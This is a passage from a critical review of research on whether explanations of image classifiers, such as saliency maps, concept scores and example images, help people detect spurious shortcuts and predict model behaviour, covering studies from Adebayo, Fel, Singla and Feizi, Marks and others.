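The planted backgrounds were harder to detect. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the model's answers were presumably mostly right. With Gradient saliency maps, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the sound model to 2.35 for the one with planted backgrounds. With SmoothGrad maps, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, the third type, testers were unconvinced by either model and rated the defective one slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81.

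Adebayo and colleagues conclude that testers relied mainly on the model's answers and failed to identify defective models from the maps. This conclusion fits the first three defects better than the fourth, planted backgrounds. Most testers said that the map for the model with this defect did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected, and with two of the three maps they rated the model well below the sound one. Testers agreed less about this model than about the other defective ones, and some still recommended it, but the maps seem to have influenced many of them.

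However, no group rated the models without maps. The researchers had pasted the dogs onto new backgrounds, and a beagle in front of a canyon may have looked odd enough to lower the rating by itself. The researchers also point out that people may rely less on labels when they know nothing about the subject. Most people can check a label that says a dog is a pug, but not one that grades the arthritis in a knee.

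### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The 2022 study added two types of explanation besides saliency maps, and a group that saw no explanations. It also used two sets of X-rays. The models sorted the X-rays of hands into five stages of development and those of knees into five grades of arthritis. The third dataset again showed ten breeds of dog.

The researchers planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class, for example children before puberty. The signals were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They then tested whether the model had learned to use the signal by calculating

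P( f(x′) = c | f(x) ≠ c ),

where x is a picture without the signal, x′ is the same picture with the signal added, f is the model's answer and c is the class that had the signal in training. This is the probability that adding the signal changes the model's answer to c. The researchers called a model "spurious" if the probability was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

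The defective models therefore depended on the signal far more than the VGG-16 network did on the watermark in photographs of safes. If an explanation does not reveal a shortcut this extreme, it is unlikely to reveal a weaker one.

### What the training examples contained

The type of explanation closest to concept images was a ranking of training examples, made with a method called influence functions. The method estimates how much the model's error on a given picture would change if a particular training picture counted for more, and lists the training pictures with the largest effect. Like concept images, these are other pictures from the dataset, but the method chooses them for that effect rather than for similar activations.

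In a first trial in their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues looked at 50 pictures with a planted background. On average, 91% of the most influential training pictures also had a planted background. How much this shows depends on how common such backgrounds were in the training data, and the researchers called for more tests. The 2022 results were similar. When the classified picture contained the signal, a defective model's top training pictures contained it more often than a sound model's did. This held for all three signals, even the blur.

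The examples thus contained the evidence a reviewer would need, but they could also be falsely reassuring. Researchers often judge such rankings by the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the same class as the classified picture. This share went up when the model was defective, presumably because all the training pictures with the tag belonged to one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure can give false confidence in a bad model. A reviewer who checks only whether the examples show the right kind of case would run the same risk.

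### Maps and concept scores for known and unknown signals

The researchers measured how similar two saliency maps look on a scale where 1 means identical. They regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table shows the range across four types of map for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's map for a picture with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
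| Cause for concern | The maps of the defective and the sound model for a picture without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The maps of the defective and the sound model for a picture with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

High values are good in the first row and bad in the other two. The maps located the tag fairly well when the picture contained it, but they hardly ever located the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. For the dogs, the Gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the sound model (0.76) than for the model that used the tag (0.71). A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relies on it.

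The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of a reviewer who has only pictures without the tag. If both models produce similar maps for these pictures, the reviewer gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, although three of the four types reached only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their own standard. But low similarity is also weak evidence that the maps would reveal the problem, since they may differ simply because the researchers trained two separate networks. Comparing two sound networks would show how much difference to expect. In practice, the reviewer also has no sound version of the model for comparison.

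The third type of explanation was TCAV, the concept test from the caption experiment. For the hands, the concepts were bones and joints that radiologists inspect to estimate age. When the researchers added the planted signal as another concept, they could detect the tag and the stripes from the scores, but not the blur. When they compared only the scores for bones and joints, the defective and sound models did not differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps, since its scores for the sound model gave no indication that the model used the tag.

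Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in a workshop paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. They proposed a different measure for comparing all types of explanation when nobody knows the signal in advance. Such measures can show that an explanation contains a clue, but researchers need an experiment with people to find out whether a reviewer would notice the clue and act on it.

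### Reviewers with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant signals, but not the other. Participants used the same scale from 1 to 5, this time to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment. The paper doesn't give the size of each group. The table shows the median ratings.

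| Explanation | Uninformed: sound model | Uninformed: defective model | Informed: sound model | Informed: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With training examples, the median was 3 in all four cases. Uninformed participants who saw the examples rated the defective model significantly lower than those who saw no explanation, but they also rated the sound model significantly lower. The examples apparently made people more doubtful about any model without helping them tell the two apart. Informed participants, who knew what kind of thing to look for, did no better. This is a poor result for example-based explanations, because the signal really was more common among the examples of a defective model.

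With concept scores and saliency maps, uninformed participants gave the sound model a 4 and the defective one a 3. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants did not clearly reject the defective model. That standard is sensible for someone who wants to keep bad models out of hospitals, but strict for judging whether explanations help at all, since participants without an explanation gave both models a 4.

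The median rating fell below the middle of the scale only when informed participants used concept scores (TCAV) to judge the defective model. The researchers conclude that TCAV was the only effective method, and only with prior knowledge of the signal. The table does not clearly support this, because informed participants with TCAV also rated the sound model a point lower than uninformed ones did, so the gap between the two models was one point in both groups. The warning may have made informed participants stricter with both models. The case for TCAV looks stronger when they are compared with informed participants who saw no explanation, who rated the defective model a point higher than the sound one. The reason for that preference is unclear, and it could be chance.

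Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The defective model's median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation in both the uninformed and informed groups, but the difference was significant only in the uninformed group. The experiment is decent evidence that none of the three explanations led uninformed reviewers to reject a bad model, but weaker evidence about how much a warning helps.

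### Someone has to think of the tag

The three types of explanation require different kinds of prior knowledge. TCAV requires the most, since it tests only the concepts that an analyst proposes. An engineer who tests only bones and joints will get plausible scores for those concepts, but no score for any irrelevant feature the model may be using.

A reviewer can use saliency maps and training examples without anyone naming the tag, but she has to look at a picture that contains it. If one X-ray in ten has a tag, a reviewer who inspects 20 at random has about a 12% chance of seeing no tagged ones. If one in a hundred has it, the chance is about 82%. With saliency maps, she also has to request the map for the right class, since the tag affected only one class in the researchers' models. When she does see a tagged picture, she still has to notice the tag among everything else in it.

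Methods that find concepts automatically could in principle propose the tag in a person's place. Adebayo and colleagues tested part of one such method, ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. Better segmentation would probably isolate the tag more often, but a blur spread over the whole background is hard to cut out.

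The researchers therefore advise using explanations to confirm a suspicion. A reviewer who suspects that the model uses a particular visible signal should choose pictures that contain it, request an explanation for the class it may be linked to, and check whether the explanation points to the signal.

### How Müller and Klausing cite the study

Müller and Klausing list the 2022 paper among the studies showing that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases. The paper supports this only when participants knew about possible signals, the signal was visible, and the explanation consisted of TCAV scores. Its main conclusion is that explanations may not help when the signal is unknown. TCAV scores are also quite unlike the five pictures in the railway experiment. The ranking of training examples, which does resemble those pictures, did not help either group.

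Müller and Klausing later qualify the claim because the earlier studies used features that are easy to isolate, whereas Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what the reviewer knows beforehand. Both explanations could be right, since the blur was hard to detect even with methods that tested for it directly, while the tag was easy to detect once someone thought of it.

The 2026 railway participants fell between the two 2022 groups, because they had been warned about excessive similarity in general. They still did not rate the AI lower for a repeated background. This fits the finding that uninformed reviewers do not reject defective models, and suggests that a general warning may not substitute for knowing the specific defect in advance.

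### Approving a model despite a known bias

All these results depend on participants' ratings of whether a model is fit to use. Sixt and colleagues avoided such ratings after pilot participants approved a model they knew to be biased. The paper does not report how many did so or why. They may have had a defensible reason, since a biased model can be very accurate on familiar data. The network in the main study classified 96.7% of its test pictures correctly, although it used colour and block shape.

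Approval rates are hard to interpret if even a few participants notice a bias but approve the model anyway. Suppose that with one explanation, 60% of participants notice the bias, but half of them approve the model, as does everyone who missed it. The approval rate is then 70%. With a second explanation, only 30% notice the bias, but all of them reject the model and everyone else approves it, so the approval rate is again 70%. The first explanation revealed the bias to twice as many people, but a study that measured only approval would find no difference between the two.

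Rejection is also ambiguous, because people sometimes mark down a sound model. The dog-breed testers did so when they saw maps from Integrated Gradients, and the later participants did so when they saw training examples. Researchers can allow for general caution by having people rate sound models as well, as both studies did. To find out what reviewers have understood, researchers also need to ask them which features the model uses. Sixt and colleagues chose this question for their main study partly because people's trust in a model depends on many things that are hard to control.

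Approval still matters because it determines whether a model is used in a hospital or on a railway. If reviewers miss the bias, a clearer explanation might change their decision. Reviewers who see it and approve the model anyway need a rule about which biases are unacceptable, or a test that shows how the model performs without the tag.

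## Predicting the model's next answer from its explanations

Forward prediction, also called simulatability, tests what people have understood about a model, not whether they approve of it. Participants study a model's answers to some pictures, usually with explanations, and then predict its answers to new pictures. The experimenters compare these predictions with the model's actual answers.

Suppose a classifier calls any animal in snow a wolf and any other animal a husky.

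| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Husky** | "Wolf" (wrong) | "Husky" (correct) |
| **Wolf** | "Wolf" (correct) | "Husky" (wrong) |

Someone who has worked out that the model relies on snow can predict all four answers, including the mistakes, while someone who believes that it recognises the animals can predict only the answers it gets right. Their predictions differ only on the model's mistakes, so a test that includes few mistakes can hardly show which belief a person holds.

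### A score for usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measure how much an explanation improves people's predictions:

usefulness = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without explanations.

People in the comparison group see the same kind of pictures with the model's answers, but no explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped, and a score below 1 means people predicted better without them.

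For example, people who saw Grad-CAM saliency maps for a biased classifier of huskies and wolves predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of its answers correctly in three successive tests, an average of 82.5%. People without explanations predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% correctly, an average of 61.6%. The usefulness of Grad-CAM in this task is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

The score cannot exceed 100% divided by the comparison group's accuracy. Here that limit is 100 / 61.6 = 1.62. If people predicted 80% of the answers without help, a perfect explanation would score only 1.25. Scores from tasks of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare.

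### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps in three scenarios. In the first, a husky and wolf classifier had a bias that participants were meant to discover. In the second, the model sorted leaves into categories that untrained people cannot tell apart, so participants had to learn a new visual strategy. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, and participants had to understand the model's complicated mistakes.

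In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without seeing explanations for them. They could look back at the studied pictures, so the test depended less on memory.

The researchers analysed responses from 242 participants in the husky scenario, 240 in the leaf scenario and 241 in the fox scenario. Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw different types of saliency map, one saw no explanation, and one saw a map that contained no information about the model. The last group was included to check whether highlighting alone improves predictions, for instance by making people look more carefully.

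Participants who recognize the animals could also do well by naming the true animal, without learning anything about the model. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the pictures so that the model classified half of them correctly. Naming the true animal then gives an accuracy of only 50%, the same as guessing.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
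| Highest possible score | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Weakest saliency map | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Best saliency map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The uninformative map made little difference, so the gains in the husky and leaf scenarios probably come from what the real maps showed. In the fox scenario, people predicted the model's answers no better with any of the maps than with no explanation.

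The balance between correct and incorrect answers allows a rough estimate of how many people had understood the husky classifier. Assume that it follows the snow without exception, that a share s of the participants know this and predict every answer, and that everyone else is right half the time. The average accuracy is then

s + (1 − s) / 2.

An accuracy of 82.5% gives s = 0.65, and 61.6% gives s = 0.23. By this estimate, about two thirds of the people with Grad-CAM maps knew the rule, compared with about a quarter of those without explanations. But many people probably had a partial idea of the rule, and the model may not have followed it as strictly as the estimate assumes.

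### Where the model looks and what it sees there

A map that highlights the snow reveals the husky bias, but a map that highlights a fox's head does not show whether the model uses the size of the ears, the colour of the fur or something people have no word for.

*Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis, considers two possible reasons why saliency maps suffice for simple biases but fail in complicated cases. The maps may contain too little information, because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, or the models may reason too differently from people. If the maps are the problem, concept-based explanations should help with the foxes, but if the models are the problem, even a good description of what a model detects may be of little use.

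Fel and colleagues tested the first explanation when they introduced CRAFT, the method that represents each concept with crops from the dataset. They used the same three scenarios and procedure. One group saw the crops and maps of where each concept appeared in the picture. A second group saw only the crops, so its explanations were the most similar to the concept images in the railway experiments. A third group saw concepts from ACE, the older method that groups similar segments of pictures.

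| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For the huskies, people who saw only crops predicted the model's answers about as well as people who saw the best saliency map. People who saw both crops and maps did clearly better, predicting 94.5% of the answers. This is among the best results for example images in any of the experiments. The model used an irrelevant background feature, so the result shows that people can learn from such images what a model will do when the background changes.

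The advantage was much smaller for the leaves, where CRAFT with maps scored 1.15 and the best saliency map 1.13. For the foxes, all three concept-based explanations scored below 1. People with ACE predicted 47.0% of the answers, 13 percentage points fewer than people without explanations. CRAFT users' accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first test to 49.4% in the last, so practice did not help them. People who guess or who name the true fox would be expected to score near 50%. Perhaps crops of ears and fur convinced some participants that the model recognised foxes properly, which would lead them to miss its mistakes.

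The fox result is evidence against the idea that saliency maps fail only because they don't show what the model detects. CRAFT may have found poor concepts for the foxes, so the result doesn't establish that the problem lies in the model.

Participants were also apparently not assigned at random to see concepts or saliency maps. Fel and colleagues list new participants only for the three concept groups (84 people in the husky scenario, 87 in the leaf scenario and 79 in the fox scenario), and the figures for the other groups seem to come from the earlier experiment. The group sizes they give for the husky scenario add up to 76, not 84. These problems are unlikely to explain the 33-point difference between CRAFT with maps and no explanation, but they matter for small differences such as those in the leaf scenario.

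### Finding the odd crop out

People can learn from a set of crops only if they see what the crops have in common. Fel and colleagues tested this separately with 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. Participants saw five crops from the same category and had to find the one that illustrated a different concept from the other four. The experts succeeded in 70.2% of cases and the laypeople in 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

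CRAFT can also split a concept into narrower ones by analysing its crops in an earlier layer. With these narrower concepts, the success rates rose to 74.8% and 67.0%. Only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant, although the experts' was almost as large. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the broad group or the narrow one, both experts and laypeople chose the narrow one about three quarters of the time.

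The crops therefore looked far from arbitrary to people. Still, laypeople failed to find the intruder in about four out of ten cases, even though they knew there was one.

### The same test with newer concepts

*VisionLogic* repeated the husky and fox scenarios with 465 participants and replaced the leaf scenario with one about otters and beavers. Its method looks for the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the model's answer. It then blurs parts of the image until one of these features switches off, and shows viewers the part whose blurring switched it off.

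VisionLogic scored higher than ACE and CRAFT in all three scenarios, significantly so for the huskies and the otters. But for the foxes, as in the earlier experiments, people did no better with any of the explanations than without one.

This time, people without explanations correctly predicted 85.7% of the model's answers for the foxes, up from 59.9% in 2022, and 89.0% for the otters and beavers. They could not have reached these figures by naming the true animal if the model was wrong half the time. Either the new pictures contained fewer mistakes, or the model's mistakes followed a pattern that was easy to see. The highest possible scores were only 1.17 for the foxes and 1.12 for the otters and beavers, so explanations could not improve predictions much. ACE scored 1.01 for the huskies, down from 1.15, so a method's score can change noticeably with the participants and pictures even when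 the scenario is nominally the same.

### Lists of concepts against ten example images

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concept-based explanations with plain example images. Their concept-based explanations listed named concepts with weights for each category, without any images. In one explanation of the category "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2 points and a sofa subtracts 1.3, so a picture with both gets 2.9 points if it contains nothing else on the list. The explanation's prediction is the category with the most points.

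The 125 online participants predicted which of four scene categories the model would choose for a new picture. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. As they marked the concepts they saw in the picture, a program calculated the points for each category. The fourth group saw ten example images that the model had assigned to each category.

| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Accuracy of prediction | Median time per picture |
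|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Ten example images | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples, which also take less time. The data are compatible with this conclusion but do not prove it. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of eight concepts over examples is about −11 to 20 percentage points.

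The accuracies also measure different things. For the concept groups, the researchers scored the category with the most points according to the concepts participants had marked, rather than the category participants chose themselves. They had picked only pictures for which the correct concepts lead to the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would score 100%. These groups' accuracies therefore show how well people recognise objects in a picture and how much their errors affect the point totals. People with example images had to make the prediction themselves, which they could do by choosing the set that looked most like the new picture.

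Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing charts of how many of the model's answers each version explained correctly. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% chose the shortest version, with 4.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise developers to use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on participants' preferences. No participants made predictions with 64 concepts, and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. Recognition got worse, but mostly between 8 and 16 concepts, so it gives no particular reason to stop at 32. Time per picture is a better argument for short lists, since people with 32 concepts took almost three times as long as those with 8 and predicted no better.

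### Predicting well without objecting

Forward prediction tests whether people notice a feature and connect it with the model's answers, which are two of the four steps from a repeated background to a lower rating. It does not test whether people consider the feature irrelevant or would rate the model lower for using it. For example, the bedroom explanation also adds 1.3 points for sky. A participant who sees sky through a window marks it and gets a better prediction without considering whether sky is relevant to bedrooms.

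People can predict a model's answers well without identifying the feature it uses. The classifier in the original husky study responded to snow or any light area at the bottom of the picture. A participant who thought it relied on brightness would have predicted most of its answers correctly, and only pictures such as a husky on pale sand could show whether "snow" or "brightness" was the better description. To learn which feature people have in mind, experimenters need to include pictures for which the possible features lead to different predictions.

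Forward prediction with such pictures could show whether Müller and Klausing's participants overlooked the AI's apparent dependence on the background or tolerated it. The experimenters could have shown them a person equally close to the tracks at a different site. Participants who predicted that the AI would call this scene harmless would have shown that they understood the risk. A simulated AI does not generate answers to new pictures, so the experimenters would have to set a rule for its answers in advance or train a real model with this flaw.

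### Knowing the answer already

The main difficulty in recent prediction studies, including those without pictures, is still that participants can predict the model's answers from their own knowledge. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test with 20 beer reviews and 20 news texts. The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so a participant who always gave the correct category would predict 80% to 90% of the models' answers without reading any explanation. However, participants first classified the texts themselves, so it is possible to check whether a prediction differs from the participant's own answer.

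*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also has people make predictions before and after they see explanations, which here are language models' explanations of their own answers. Comparing each person's two sets of predictions accounts for differences in prior knowledge, but some people may improve simply because they get a second look.

Another solution is to choose behaviour that people cannot know beforehand, as with the leaves. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched a program move through a task and predicted its next action without knowing what pattern it followed. A language model then explained the behaviour in words, and participants predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high with these explanations as with no explanation or two simpler kinds of explanation.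 The explanations did not differ significantly from those human experts wrote. This is strong evidence that explanations can convey a rule people do not already know, but these participants read a description of the rule and did not have to work it out from a set of examples.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants look at five images that strongly activate a unit in a vision model, with marks showing how strongly each patch activates it, and describe the concept themselves. They then predict whether the unit's activation will be low, medium or high in 16 patches of each of ten new images. Knowing an image's true category helps little with these predictions. However, the 21 initial participants took 25 minutes on average for only two units, and predicting a unit's activation does not show whether the unit affects the model's final answer.

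Because experiments with people are slow, some researchers use language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that these models can rely on prior knowledge of the task without using the explanations. In one set of experiments, explanations changed their predictions only slightly. A person or a language model could predict "husky" for every husky without using the explanations, and high accuracy on pictures that the classifier gets right would hide this.

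## Asking about irrelevance directly, or showing it

People who predict a model's answers never have to consider whether the model should work the way it does, and reviewers who rate a model have to think of that question themselves. Some researchers have made the question easier to consider, either by asking people directly whether a feature is relevant to the task or by showing an explanation in which everything the model ignores has visibly changed.

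### Part of the object, or something beside it?

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked online workers about the features a network used to recognise 232 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. They took the candidate features from the network itself so that they could find irrelevant ones nobody had thought of. They chose a version of ResNet-50 that resists small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because units in such networks tend to respond to things people recognise.

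The last layer before the output has 2,048 units, too many to check for every category. For each category, the researchers therefore calculated

importance of a unit = its average activation × its weight in the category's score,

where the average covers the training images that the network assigned to the category. They kept the five most important units, which gave 232 × 5 = 1,160 pairs of a category and a unit.

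For each pair, workers saw the five images from the category that activated the unit most, each with a heatmap marking the region that activated it. Another row showed the same images altered to activate the unit even more. Workers also saw the category's name and definition, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs of the object. They then said whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each pair, and the feature counted as irrelevant if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

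By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) were irrelevant, and 93 of the 232 categories had at least one. Examples include fingers for "band aid", food for "plate" and flowers for "butterfly". For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were irrelevant. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) asked workers the same question about the other 768 categories and found a similar rate, even though the researchers had picked the first 232 because networks classify them especially well or especially badly. Across all 1,000 categories, 630 of the 5,000 features (13%) were irrelevant, and 357 categories had at least one.

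A majority vote doesn't show how many workers agreed. All five agreed that a unit for "barn spider" responded to the main object, but a vote of three to two would have counted just as much. Because most of the features were relevant, even a small error rate could mislabel many of them as irrelevant. If each worker independently misjudged 20% of the relevant features, a majority would misjudge about 6% of them, or roughly 60 features. More than a third of the 160 "irrelevant" features would then be mistakes. The 20% is hypothetical, but the workers spent only about 45 seconds on each task, based on pay of ten cents a task and about eight dollars an hour.

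Singla and Feizi also checked whether five images were enough to identify a feature. For each of the 160 irrelevant features, they took the category's 65 training images that most activated the unit. They showed workers the top five and bottom five of these, again with heatmaps, and asked whether both sets highlighted the same thing. A majority said yes for 152 features (95%). This supports using a few example images to represent what a unit detects, at least when heatmaps mark the region.

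### What the question leaves out

The workers had much less to do than the railway participants. The network's weights had already shown that each feature affected its output, and the heatmap showed the workers where to look. Singla and Feizi considered the heatmap necessary because images can share more than one attribute. For example, one set showed ground, water and sky, and only the heatmap made clear that the unit responded to the ground. The workers relied on it heavily. Their written reasons use "highlighted" more than 1,200 times, but "amplified", the word for the altered images, only 29 times.

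The study shows that people can sort features once someone has isolated them and asked, but not that they would have noticed the fingers on their own. Nobody asked the workers to rate the network, so the study also doesn't show that they would have thought less of a model that used the fingers.

Even how people sort attributes into relevant and irrelevant depends on the wording of the question. The first version defined an irrelevant attribute as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then called limbs irrelevant for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. In the final version, workers were asked whether the attribute was part of the object, which made limbs relevant.

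This wording works for objects but would fail for the railway scenes, where "dangerous" describes the distance between a person and the tracks rather than an object. A worker who took the person for the main object would have to call the tracks a separate object or background, which would count the most relevant thing in the picture as irrelevant. The answers also don't show whether a cue is harmful or helpful. For example, the other keys on a keyboard are not part of the space bar, but they are sensible clues for identifying it. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss features without a location, such as a person's gender, because a heatmap cannot mark them.

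The researchers then tested how much an ordinary ResNet-50 uses the features the workers had sorted. They added noise to the highlighted regions, keeping it mild enough to leave the content recognisable, and measured how far accuracy fell on the 65 images. For "band aid", noise on the fingers lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points. For "drake", noise on any of the irrelevant features, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a relevant feature such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. But noise on an irrelevant feature of "bullet train" lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the model does not necessarily rely on a feature just because people call it irrelevant.

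Averaged over categories, noise in relevant regions lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise in irrelevant regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two. The noise may also have been too imprecise to reveal a difference, since the masks only roughly follow the features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), a later search for such features in ImageNet, notes the lack of a difference in its review of this line of work.

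### Removing what a reader calls irrelevant

If a person can say which features are irrelevant, developers can try to remove them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier had learned to use gender as a shortcut.

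The units of a language model rarely respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite the activations x of a layer as a sum of many directions, only a few of them active at a time:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is how active it is, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the sum doesn't capture. To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each one to zero. This left 67 features. For each, they read the passages from a large text collection that activated it most and looked at the words whose probability it affected most. They then switched off the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote words associated with women.

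They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer helps predict the answer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
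| 55 features removed by judgment | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features almost eliminated the shortcut. Choosing features by these judgments worked as well as using gender labels to find the 55 most responsible features, and it worked better for the group on which the classifier performed worst. After retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

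The experiment is weaker evidence about people, because the readers were Marks and colleagues themselves, who had built the shortcut into the data and knew what to look for. They write that the method works even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. This is plausible, because the procedure presents all 67 features without marking any as suspect, but testing it would require readers who had not planted the signal. In another experiment in the paper, crowdworkers rated the features as much easier to interpret than the model's units, but they did not judge relevance. When Marks and colleagues tried to sort the units by relevance, as they had sorted the features, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

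*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still presents the method as a way to reduce a model's reliance on misleading correlations. Some evidence also comes from people who did not design the model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* summarises two earlier studies in which participants chose concepts to remove from image models after the data had changed. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than retraining the model or having a program search for the best removals. These participants were also given a list of concepts and told to remove some.

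### Changing everything the model ignores

A direct question presents one feature at a time and leaves the judgment to the viewer. An alterfactual explanation tries to show in a single picture what a model ignores. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, illustrate this with a model that decides on loans. A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have received the loan with a higher income, which leaves open whether gender also counted. An alterfactual explanation would be that the decision would be the same whatever the applicant's gender.

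More precisely, let x be the input, M the model and B its decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two answers. An alterfactual is an altered input a that maximises the difference d(x, a) while

M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B).

The model must give the same answer, and the altered input must be as far from the decision boundary as the original. The second condition is needed because the answer can stay the same even when a feature the model uses changes. For example, if a model uses shaft length to recognize boots and a picture of a boot is far from the boundary, shortening the shaft slightly will not change the answer, but it will move the picture closer to the boundary.

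Mertes and colleagues call a feature irrelevant if it does not contribute to the model's decision. This report calls such a feature unused, and it may still be relevant to the task. For example, a loan model that ignored income would have an alterfactual with a completely different income, which would reveal a serious flaw.

The definition also has a gap, as the researchers acknowledge, because a constant distance does not guarantee that only unused features have changed. Suppose a model's output is twice the height of the shaft plus the height of the heel. Lowering the shaft by one unit and raising the heel by two leaves the output unchanged, although the model uses both features.

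To produce the pictures, they trained a generator, a network that turns an original image into an altered one. Four terms in its training objective correspond to the requirements:

1. An adversarial term makes the picture realistic. A second network tries to tell generated pictures from real ones of the intended class, and the generator learns to fool it.
2. A classification term penalises pictures to which the model gives a different answer.
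3. A similarity term penalises resemblance to the original. It uses a measure called SSIM, which follows human perception and is 1 for identical pictures.
4. A distance term penalises movement towards or away from the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary is hard to compute, so the researchers approximate it with a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, trained on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer.

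The distance in the last term has no sign, so a picture equally far from the boundary but on the wrong side would also satisfy it. The classification term rules out such pictures. For counterfactuals, the researchers reversed the target class and the similarity term, and dropped the distance term.

A simple network classified small greyscale pictures of ankle boots and sneakers with 96.7% accuracy. It gave the same answer for 96.2% of the alterfactuals generated from these pictures, although their average similarity to the originals was only 0.32. The alterfactuals changed the colour of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft.

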